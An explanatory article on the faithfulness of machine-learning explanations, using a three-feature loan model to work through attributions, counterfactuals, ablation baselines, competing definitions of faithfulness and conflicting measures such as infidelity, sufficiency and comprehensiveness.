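# Fidelity of model explanations: what must be preserved and how it can be enforced

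## Models, explanations and a worked example

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of why the model gives its outputs. Banks, hospitals and engineers want such accounts because the models they use are often too large for anyone to read. Several families of methods now produce these accounts as heat maps over an image, lists of important factors or plain sentences. Faithfulness, which many authors call "fidelity", is the degree to which an explanation is true of the model. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is true.

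### A model small enough to see whole

A model is a function that takes in features and returns a score. Features are the separate facts that describe a case, such as a yearly income, a blood pressure, a pixel or a word. The score is the number the model gives to the output in question, such as the probability that a borrower will repay. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe lending decisions using a function *f* that turns an applicant's record *x* into a score *f*(*x*), and the bank grants the loan when the score reaches a threshold. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside *f* until its scores fit past cases, and the resulting rule may be spread across millions of unlabelled numbers.

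A much smaller model decides loan applications at a bank. The bank records three yes-or-no features of each applicant: steady income, collateral (property the bank can seize if the loan goes bad) and a guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the applicant cannot). These features give eight possible applicants. The model approves those with steady income AND (collateral OR a guarantor).

| Row | Steady income | Collateral | Guarantor | Score | Decision |
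|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1 | approve |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 1 | approve |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 1 | approve |
| 4 | yes | no | no | 0 | refuse |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | 0 | refuse |
| 6 | no | yes | no | 0 | refuse |
| 7 | no | no | yes | 0 | refuse |
| 8 | no | no | no | 0 | refuse |

The applicant in row 1 has all three, and the bank approves her loan. She may ask why, which calls for a local explanation, one that covers a single input and perhaps its near neighbours. A regulator is more likely to ask how the model decides in general, which calls for a global explanation. The two explanations can differ. For example, rows 3 and 4 show that a guarantor can change the outcome, but it makes no difference for this applicant because she also has collateral.

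The loan model needs no separate explanation for the regulator, because its rule can be read directly. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) write this as *E*(*f*) = *f*, where *f* is a model that people can read directly and *E*(*f*) is its explanation. Such models include short decision trees, rule lists and weighted sums of a few features. Most explanation methods are post hoc, meaning that people apply them after training to a model they can't read. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) repeats the long-standing objection that these methods only approximate the original model and may misdescribe it.

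Readable models can also reveal patterns their builders would not have thought to look for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) retells the best-known case, a model of pneumonia deaths that Caruana and colleagues published in 2015. The model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a doctor can inspect each one, and asthma turned out to *lower* the predicted risk. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients aggressively, but using it to decide who needs care would have been dangerous. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that in high-stakes settings a readable model usually gives up little accuracy, and that anyone who claims otherwise should have to show it. Her claim about accuracy may well hold for a table of patient records, but it is harder to believe for photographs or free text, where no single pixel or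 word means much by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that the claim needs testing in each case. Size is also an obstacle, since the table above would have more than a billion rows if it covered thirty yes-or-no features instead of three.

### The forms an explanation can take

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance. For the applicant in row 1, one possible attribution is income 1, collateral 0, guarantor 0, where each number is how much the score falls when only that feature is removed. The popular methods SHAP and LIME compute attributions in different ways. A rationale picks out a subset of the input, such as "income and collateral", as the basis of the output.

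A counterfactual is an altered input used to see whether the model's output changes. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions. Its example is an applicant whom a lender refused on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted on £45,000. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) also uses them for approvals, where they answer the question "How much was I accepted by?" From such a counterfactual, the applicant in row 1 would learn that she would not have got the loan without steady income.

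A neural network can also be explained by a circuit, a subset of its components claimed to produce a given behaviour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one in the company's model Claude. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is, Claude first activated internal features that represent Dallas being in Texas, then others that link Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the intermediate step contributed to the answer, though Anthropic concedes that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

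Language models can also produce a self-explanation, a verbal account of why they gave an output. The same researchers had Claude add 36 and 59 and then asked how it had got 95. Claude described the school method of carrying the one. They had found two parallel paths inside the network, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. The self-explanation was therefore wrong about how Claude had added, although the method it described is correct.

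### Removing a feature

Many explanation methods, and many of the checks on them, depend on ablation: removing or replacing part of an input, or part of a network, to see how the output changes. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) puts the input version in a formula. If *x* is the whole input and *r* the part to remove, the effect of *r* is

*d*( *f*(*x*), *f*(*x* without *r*) ),

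where *d* measures the difference between two outputs. One example there is a quiz question that comes with a hint; the experimenter deletes the hint and looks at whether the answer moves. In the loan model *d* can be plain subtraction. Removing income takes row 1 to row 5, a change of 1 − 0 = 1. Removing collateral takes it to row 3, a change of 1 − 1 = 0.

Most models require a value for every feature, so a removed feature's value has to be replaced with another. The baseline is the set of reference values used as replacements. Subhash and colleagues write *x*<sub>S</sub> for the input that keeps the features in a subset *S* and sets all the others to their baseline values. For the loan model, the baseline is "absent" for every feature, so removing a feature means setting it to absent. This is an easy choice because many real applicants have no collateral. An income in dollars has no such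 obvious baseline. Setting it to zero compares the applicant with someone who earns nothing, while setting it to the mean compares her with a typical customer. The same income may look decisive in the first comparison and trivial in the second.

The problem is worse with images, because a photograph with black squares in it may be unlike anything the model saw in training. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out regions unrelated to the tumour flips the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumour is still in plain view. Anyone who measured importance by the change in output would conclude that those regions were part of the evidence for a tumour. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that this kind of distortion could make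 LIME's attributions indistinguishable from random ones.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, gave networks images made entirely of baseline, and for most of the baselines they tried, the network still predicted some class with confidence. They wanted a baseline that removes information while keeping the image close to the model's training data. None of the existing baselines did both. Those that removed more information produced images less like the training data.

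This problem has partial remedies. Some image models cut a picture into patches and can drop a patch without putting anything in its place. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and fit a small correction to its outputs, so that predictions on ablated inputs agree better with predictions on the originals. The correction takes little compute and seems to work, but the attributions describe the corrected model, which differs slightly from the one the hospital runs. The loan model doesn't have this problem, because each of its eight rows is an ordinary application.

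### Two explanations of one approval

Suppose the applicant in row 1 receives a letter saying that the bank approved her loan because of her steady income. A bank employee looking at the same file says it was because of her collateral. A loan officer would accept either explanation, but one cannot tell from lending practice which is correct, because they disagree about what this model did.

Whether each explanation is true depends on what "because of" means, and we can check each meaning against the table. It may mean that she would not have got the loan without the feature, which we can test by changing that feature alone. Income passes this test, since row 5 is a refusal. Collateral fails, since row 3 is still an approval because her guarantor makes up for the missing collateral. A reader of the letter might instead take it to mean that steady income was enough. That is false, since row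 4 has steady income and nothing else, and the model refuses. Or the colleague may have meant only that the model takes collateral into account. That is true, since rows 2 and 4 differ only in collateral and get different decisions.

So whether the same two sentences are true depends on which rows one compares. The earlier attribution (income 1, collateral 0, guarantor 0) has the same weakness. Each number is correct as the effect of removing one feature alone, but someone who concludes from the two zeros that both the collateral and the guarantor can be dropped ends up in row 4, with no loan.

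To call either explanation true, we therefore have to state its claim precisely enough to know which altered inputs would test it, then run the model on those inputs. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) make a similar demand of explanations in general. A description of how features drive a model's predictions implies that one could use it to predict the model's outputs, and those predictions can turn out to be wrong.

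Outside toy examples, people make such predictions without noticing. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old woman with $4,000 in her account whose bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to save for two years. This assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. The counterfactual supports neither assumption, because it covers only a single altered version of the applicant. For a random forest, a common type of model for tabular data, they show a decision boundary where moving further past the counterfactual reverses the decision again. Her plan could therefore fail even if the bank's statement was correct.

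### What a false explanation costs

People who read an explanation are usually about to act on it. Suppose a doctor reads that a model recommended an insulin dose because of a high glucose reading. She will accept the dose if she trusts the reading and override it if she knows the meter was faulty. If the model actually relied on yesterday's dose, she has checked the wrong input either way. Reading any explanation is also likely to make her trust the model more. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, attributions, counterfactuals and rules all increased clinicians' trust in a model that predicts whether patients will deteriorate.

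He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested how bad explanations affect clinicians' dosing decisions. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, and the researchers compared these with an expert panel's choices. The average error was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 when the clinicians saw the model's suggested dose, and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation, though the improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations without telling the clinicians, so that the contribution listed for one feature belonged to another. The benefit, measured by a combined score for accuracy and confidence, shrank and sometimes reversed, and junior doctors were affected most.

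The experiment was small, with only ten cases and eight doctors. The shuffled explanations were also medically odd by design, so the experiment cannot separate the harm of being false from the harm of being implausible. A false explanation that makes good medical sense would probably be harder to catch. Even the genuine explanations may misdescribe the dosing model, because He and colleagues had constrained them to agree with medical knowledge without changing the model.

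Accuracy on test data often won't reveal a bug to a developer, because test data tend to contain the same misleading patterns as the training data, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. Developers therefore turn to explanations of individual mistakes. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) describes a classifier that mistook a jay for a little blue heron. Existing methods explained the mistake with "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which would fit many bird photographs. The paper's own method produced "wetland habitat", and most of the heron pictures in the training data do show wetlands. This is only one image, and a match with the training data is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee,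 Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explanation is useful for debugging only if a test could prove it wrong. It is hard to think of a test that "bird in motion" would fail, but "wetland habitat" suggests an experiment in which the developer puts the jay on a dry background and checks whether the classifier still predicts a heron.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, consider an engineer who takes over a network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays, without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. To study this situation, they built models with known faults by planting a signal (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. They then tested whether each model relied on the signal by adding it to clean images and counting how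 many switched to that class. They classed a model as faulty if more than 85 percent switched and as normal if fewer than 10 percent did.

Attribution methods could identify a visible tag when the investigator already knew to look for one. They did worse with the blur, and they sometimes highlighted a signal that the model ignored, which would lead the engineer to repair a fault that does not exist. The researchers also recruited 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Without a warning about the planted signal, participants could not detect the model's reliance on it with any of the explanations. With a warning, only a test of the model's dependence on concepts that the user names in advance helped, and only when the signal was visible.

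## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. Newer work, such as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still relies on this definition. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it slightly differently, as one that accurately represents the model's *behaviour* on a particular input. A reasoning process happens inside the model, whereas its behaviour is only which outputs follow from which inputs, so an explanation can be right about one and wrong about the other.

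### Plausibility, correctness, stability and sincerity

Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility by imagining a text classifier that comes with a heat map of important words. The heat map highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the classifier more when the heat map looks sensible, so they make better decisions with it, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither users' performance nor their opinion of an explanation is evidence of faithfulness. Anyone who knew the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness by eye would not need the explanation. Explanations are most dangerous when they are plausible and false, as when a judge believes a wrong account of why a model predicts that a defendant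 will reoffend.

Faithfulness is also separate from whether the model is right. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" was a faithful account of the pneumonia model, although asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. Conversely, carrying the one is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but Claude did not add them that way. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu under which a good argument for an answer need not describe how the model reached it. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg object to grading explanations against ones written by people. Mistaken predictions need explaining too, and a faithful explanation of one will often look wrong.

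Scientists sometimes treat a faithful explanation of an accurate model as a discovery about nature. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even if the model predicts perfectly and the explanation describes it perfectly. Accuracy is how well the model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither involves how nature produces the outcomes. For example, a model might predict rain from the number of people carrying umbrellas, and a faithful explanation would cite the umbrellas even though they don't cause rain.

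Stability is also distinct from faithfulness. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists "unfaithful" and "unstable" as separate faults, where unstable explanations differ even though the model and the data are the same. Its example of an unfaithful explanation cites "employment stability", which the model does not use. Software that gave this reason to every applicant would be stable but always wrong. Unstable explanations, in turn, can be true. For the applicant in row 1 of the loan table, income and collateral are enough for approval with or without a guarantor, and income and a guarantor are enough with or without collateral. Software that gave one of these reasons on one run and the other on the next would be unstable, but both reasons would be true.

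A sincere explanation, one the speaker believes, can still be false. A loan officer may honestly think she refused an applicant over his income when his accent swayed her. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares language models' accounts of themselves with this kind of mistaken introspection, which psychologists have documented in people. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) gives a reason to expect it in models: the features that influence a model while it writes an explanation may not be the ones that influenced its answer. So even if we knew that a model's explanation was sincere, we would still have to check it.

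### Three assumptions about reasoning

Researchers had been testing faithfulness in many ways without a shared formal definition. Jacovi and Goldberg traced these tests to three assumptions. They did not endorse the assumptions, all of which have counterexamples.

According to the model assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If the assumption holds, a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter used this idea to test attention maps, which show how heavily a network weights each word. They trained networks that copied another network's predictions but had different attention maps. However, two programs for the bank's loan rule show that the assumption can fail. Program A checks income, refuses at once if there is none, and otherwise looks for collateral or a guarantor. Program B stores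 the eight rows of the table as a list and looks the applicant up. They make identical decisions, but a correct description of how A works would be wrong for B.

The prediction assumption holds that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation is unfaithful if it changes a lot when the input barely changes and the output stays the same. But the assumption can fail. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone who earns at least £30,000, and also anyone who earns less but has a guarantor. Two applicants with guarantors earn £29,999 and £30,001. The model approves both, but only the first needed the guarantor. A method that gave them the same explanation would be wrong about one of them.

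Heat maps depend on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The assumption fails even for a phrase as short as "not bad". "Bad" alone is unfavourable and "not" alone is neutral, but together they are mildly favourable. Adding up a separate number for each word cannot reproduce this change in meaning.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers should stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so it will differ from that reasoning on some inputs. A determined critic can therefore find a counterexample to any method. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that is unlikely to be found. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of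 inputs. For example, a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

Grading faithfulness by degree makes sense for a method, which produces many explanations, some true and some false, and for a numerical claim, which can be off by a little or a lot. It makes less sense for a single plain claim. For example, "The bank would have refused her without steady income" is simply true of the applicant in row 1.

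### An explanation needs a claim

If faithfulness is truth about the model, then only something that can be true or false can be faithful or unfaithful. A heat map is a grid of numbers, so it is neither faithful nor unfaithful until someone specifies what a high number means.

A highlighted word in a heat map is ambiguous. Suppose a classifier calls the review "superb acting and a wonderful story" positive, and the explanation highlights "superb". This could mean that the output depends on the word, or that the word is enough for the output. These two claims have different comparison sets, which are the altered or related inputs used to test them. To test dependence, we delete "superb" and keep everything else. The classifier will probably still answer "positive" because of "wonderful", so the claim of dependence is false. To test whether the word is enough, we keep only "superb". The answer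 is probably "positive" again, so the second claim is true. For "not" in "not bad", the results would be reversed. "Enough" can also mean, more strictly, that "superb" guarantees a positive output whatever the other words are, and "hardly superb" would refute that.

Existing measures of faithfulness test different claims. Shanklin and colleagues argue that each measure attributes a claim to the explanation and then tests whether the model's behaviour agrees with it. In their view, requiring faithfulness leaves open which claim to test, so the setting has to justify the choice. They examine the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse a loan, which list the "principal reasons". An applicant who reads "high debt" could take it to mean that she would have got the loan with less debt, or that anyone with similar debt would be refused. The law requires the reasons to reflect the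 real basis of the decision, but they find that this settles only some of the choices involved in testing them.

Readers also add claims of their own. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses text classifiers that work in two stages. A selector picks out some of the words, and a predictor that sees only those words gives the output. Researchers commonly accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably saw nothing else. The paper imagines a review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, and it has also learned to imitate the highlights people make, which avoid words like that. It predicts "negative" because of "Iran" but sends "disappointed" to the predictor. If we change "Iran"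 to "Hawaii", the output becomes positive.

The predictor did see only "disappointed", but most readers would wrongly conclude that this word determined the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg call the chain of causes in the model the *causal attribution*, and the human-like intentions that readers see behind it the *social attribution*. They want the two to match. The audience affects only which claim an explanation conveys. Whether that claim is true still depends on the model, so being plausible does not make an explanation faithful.

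Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, would build the claim into the explanation. For them, an explanation consists of a hypothesis about what part of a model does, plus evidence that the hypothesis is true. Attributions alone do not qualify, though they can serve as evidence. One of their examples is the hypothesis that part of a medical model produces a U-shaped risk curve with its minimum at age 50. The evidence is that this part computes

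*b*(age − 50)² + *c*,

with *b* greater than zero. Its slope is zero at 50 and increases with age, so the curve must have its minimum there. A patient can understand the hypothesis without following the algebra, and a statistician can check the algebra. For larger parts of a model, where nobody can derive a formula, the evidence has to come from experiments such as ablation. These can show that a hypothesis fits the cases tried, but not that it holds for every case.

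Their proposal is weak in one respect: it counts evidence as adequate if the intended audience accepts the method behind it, and some audiences accept poor methods. The proposal does at least ensure that a more demanding reader has a definite statement to check.

### The same outputs by different steps

Suppose someone describes program A and we ask whether the description is also faithful to program B. "Nobody without steady income gets a loan" is true of both. "The program checks income first and, if there is none, ignores everything else" is true only of A, since B needs all three facts to find the right row. "The program computes income AND (collateral OR guarantor)" is true of B as a summary of which applicants get loans, but false as a description of its steps.

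Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, name this distinction. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory faithfulness*, which could more plainly be called mechanistic faithfulness, if its steps also match the steps inside the model. For a neural network, they define this using activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. The explanation has to imply values *s*<sub>i</sub> for every layer *i*, and it is faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that these values are close to the network's real activations *x*<sub>i</sub>. An account of a network's general strategy that does not specify what happens at each layer cannot meet this definition.

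They also borrow three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes, by which algorithm, and on what physical machinery. Programs A and B compute the same thing using different algorithms. Two copies of A on different computers would also share the algorithm, so a description of one copy's steps would be faithful to the other.

The kind of faithfulness someone needs depends on what they plan to do. An applicant who wants to know what would have got her the loan only needs an explanation to match the program's behaviour. A programmer also needs to know how the program works if the bank starts to require both collateral and a guarantor. In A, she changes one OR to AND. If she believed that B worked the same way, she would look for an OR that isn't there, when she actually has to edit rows 2 and 3.

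She could not discover her mistake by testing outputs, because the two programs give the same output for all eight possible applicants. She would have to look inside the program or change it, for instance by altering one stored row and seeing that only one kind of applicant is affected. Šekrst and Geld raise the same problem for a common way of studying language models, in which researchers train a more readable network to imitate the original. If the researchers compare only outputs, the readable parts may correspond to nothing in the original. Šekrst and Geld regard the experiment that swapped Texas for California inside Claude as better evidence, because the researchers observed the effect on the original model's answer. However, the swapped features still came from the imitation network.

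### Whether a simplification can be faithful

Nobody can read a full account of a large network's steps, so any usable explanation has to be simpler than the model. Cynthia Rudin has argued that explanations of black-box models therefore "must be wrong". *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument. Let *K*(*f*) be the length of the shortest program that computes the model *f*, and let *g* be an explanation that also turns inputs into outputs. If *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*) by more than a fixed constant, then *g* and *f* must disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, contradicting the definition of *K*(*f*).

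The theorem is correct but limits explanations less than it may seem to. It guarantees only one disagreement, which could be on an input that never occurs. It also concerns the length of the shortest program that reproduces the model's behaviour, and a real model may be longer than that. Program B, for example, stores eight rows, but a one-line rule describes its behaviour exactly. Most importantly, the theorem applies only to explanations that could replace the model on every input. Rao shows that an explanation of a limited region can be much simpler and still accurate there. Similarly, "nobody without steady income gets a loan" is true of every applicant but shorter than the loan rule, because it leaves open what happens to applicants with steady income.

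Many popular methods do produce a stand-in for the model, however. LIME makes altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. A neural network does not compute a weighted sum of this kind, and the two sometimes disagree. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out the resulting objection as an argument with three premises:

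1. The explanation does not compute the same function as the model.
2. It reproduces the model's outputs imperfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not provide much understanding.

Fleisher grants the first two and rejects the third, because many scientific models have both faults and still help people understand things. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas molecules do not interact, yet it explains how pressure, volume and temperature are related. A well-known model of why vampire bats share food with unlucky neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These falsehoods are idealisations, which keep the model simple, indicate what makes no difference, or remove complications so that one pattern stands out. Fleisher finds all three benefits in LIME, which uses simple sums, greys out the parts of an image it treats as irrelevant, and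 considers mainly small changes to the input.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that falsehood alone does not disqualify an explanation, but points out that idealisations can fail. Sullivan adopts an account of idealisation on which a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result in question. The gas law leaves out interactions that make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature, and physicists know to use another equation under other conditions. A Dutch health institute, however, modelled nitrogen pollution on the assumption that deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while those from farms travelled much further. This saved computing time but attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

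One test of that standard is whether the model's decision stays the same when any combination of the features an explanation treats as irrelevant is removed. The earlier attribution for the applicant in row 1 fails if its zeros for collateral and guarantor mean "irrelevant", because removing both would change the decision. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied this test to LIME or SHAP, but thought both were at risk of failing it, partly because other researchers had built models for which these methods hid the most important feature. Fleisher also concedes that the methods often disagree and may not yet be well supported in many of their uses.

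Fleisher's argument therefore defends simplified explanations in general, but not any particular one. The gas law is useful because physicists use it only to claim that real gases behave *approximately* this way under certain conditions, which is true. A LIME explanation could come with a similar claim that anyone with access to the model could check, such as "for changes of up to £1,000 in income, this sum predicts the model's score to within 0.02".

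## Measures of faithfulness and why they disagree

Checking a claim such as "this sum predicts the model's score to within 0.02" tells us about only one explanation. To compare explanation methods, researchers want a number for how faithful each explanation is. Most proposed measures involve altering the input, running the model again and comparing its new score with what the explanation implies. Two such measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

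### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a set of predictions. Let φ be the list of attributions and *I* a change to the input, so that the altered input is *x* − *I*. The attribution predicts that the score will fall by φ·*I*, which is each feature's attribution times the change in that feature, added up. *Infidelity* is the average squared error of these predictions:

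INFD(φ) = E<sub>*I*</sub> [ ( φ·*I* − ( *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*) ) )² ].

E<sub>*I*</sub> is the average over the changes the investigator chooses to try. A lower score is better, and zero means every prediction was exact. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0 in the loan model, φ·*I* is the sum of the removed features' attributions.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for rationales in text. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the score falls when one deletes the rationale *R*. *Sufficiency* is how far it falls when one keeps *R* and deletes everything else:

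comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*<sub>R</sub>)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model relied on the deleted words. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because a small fall means the rationale was almost enough by itself. For the applicant in row 1 of the loan table, the rationale "income" gets the best possible comprehensiveness (1, since deleting income gives row 5) and the worst possible sufficiency (1, since income alone gives row 4). The rationale "income and collateral" gets the best possible value on both.

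To evaluate an attribution this way, DeYoung and colleagues first turn it into a rationale by taking the highest-ranked words. They either take as many words as people typically marked in that dataset, or average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent. On film reviews, attention weights agreed more closely than LIME did with the words people had marked, but deleting LIME's words lowered the score more (0.187 against 0.129). They offered both measures as a starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

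Both measures can mislead when a model has a default answer. Suppose we explain why the bank refused the applicant in row 5, so the score is now the model's support for refusal. The model also refuses an applicant with no features, so an empty rationale is perfectly sufficient. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found this problem in a model that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and classifies an empty comment as harmless. They rescaled both measures by the difference between the scores on the full input and on an empty one, which made the near-empty rationales for harmless comments look much less sufficient. Rescaling doesn't help with the loan refusal, because the difference is zero and the rescaled measures are undefined.

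### A reversal worked by hand

Consider two attributions for the applicant in row 1, each listing income, collateral and guarantor in that order:

A = (2/3, 1/6, 1/6)

B = (1, 0, 0)

Attribution A gives each feature its Shapley value, which averages the feature's effect over different combinations of the other features. Attribution B is the earlier one, which gives each feature the effect of removing it alone. The table compares the fall in score that each attribution predicts with the actual fall.

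| Removed | Actual fall | A predicts | B predicts | A's squared error | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Collateral | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/36 | 0 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/36 | 0 |
| **Mean, one feature removed** | | | | **1/18** | **0** |
| Income and collateral | 1 | 5/6 | 1 | 1/36 | 0 |
| Income and guarantor | 1 | 5/6 | 1 | 1/36 | 0 |
| Collateral and guarantor | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 1 |
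| **Mean, two features removed** | | | | **1/6** | **1/3** |

B has lower infidelity than A when we remove one feature at a time, but higher infidelity when we remove pairs. The model and the attributions are the same in both halves of the table. A single pair, collateral and guarantor, causes the reversal.

A is not the best attribution for pairs either. The attribution (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) predicts all three pair removals exactly, although readers would think from it that steady income matters no more than a guarantor. If we count all six removals equally, A's mean error is 1/9 and B's is 1/6. Removing all three features causes a fall of 1, and no other attribution that adds up to 1 has a smaller mean error than A.

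Yeh and colleagues proved that the attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on how the test alters the input. If the test removes one feature at a time, the best attribution lists how much the score changes when each feature is removed. If it makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution approaches the gradient, which is how steeply the score changes with each feature. If it removes all combinations of features, weighted in a certain way, the best attribution is the Shapley values. An investigator's choice of altered inputs may therefore determine which explanation method scores best.

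### Three choices in every measure

Shanklin and colleagues extend this point to other measures. In their analysis, the designer of a measure chooses which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements into one number. They rewrote eight published measures in these terms, without changing how each one ranks explanations, and sorted them into three groups.

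| Group | Measure | Alteration | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions match score changes | Infidelity | Any chosen change | Attributions predict the size of the change in score |
| | Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features | Larger attribution sums go with larger falls |
| Output depends on the chosen features | Comprehensiveness | Delete the rationale | Score falls |
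| | Area over the perturbation curve | Disturb features from the top of the ranking down | Score falls early |
| | Prediction gap on important features | Add noise to top-ranked features | Score moves in either direction |
| Chosen features support the output, or the rest make no difference | Sufficiency | Keep only the rationale | Score stays high |
| | Insertion | Restore top-ranked pixels to a blurred image | Score recovers early |
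| | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Add noise to the other features | Score stays put |

Even measures in the same group can give different results. When we remove one feature at a time from the loan application, faithfulness correlation gives both A and B a perfect 1. A gets this score because its numbers, like the actual falls, are highest for income and equal for the other two features. The correlation is unaffected by A predicting a fall of 2/3 where the actual fall is 1, but infidelity penalises that error. When we remove two features at a time, the correlation is undefined because all three falls are the same.

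Shanklin and colleagues also proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all conflict with one another. Their example is a model that scores 20 when all four of its features are present. Removing each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They scored three attributions, using each one's two highest-ranked features as its rationale.

| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
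|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one measure. The top one perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but the model scores only 1 when just that attribution's two highest-ranked features are present. The measures disagree even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

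### Inputs unlike the training data

Unfamiliar inputs, such as the partly blacked-out brain scan, distort these measures just as they distort attributions. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a randomly chosen 90 percent of the pixels in each image with the average colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent, but a new classifier trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5 percent. The damaged images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so the original classifier failed mainly because the inputs were unfamiliar.

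ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests an explanation method by deleting the pixels it ranks highest from every training and test image, training a new model from scratch and measuring its accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the better the method scores. A check of the procedure used artificial data with sixteen features, only four of them informative, and a ranking that put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until removal reached the informative features. When ROAR was applied to three collections of photographs, several popular methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

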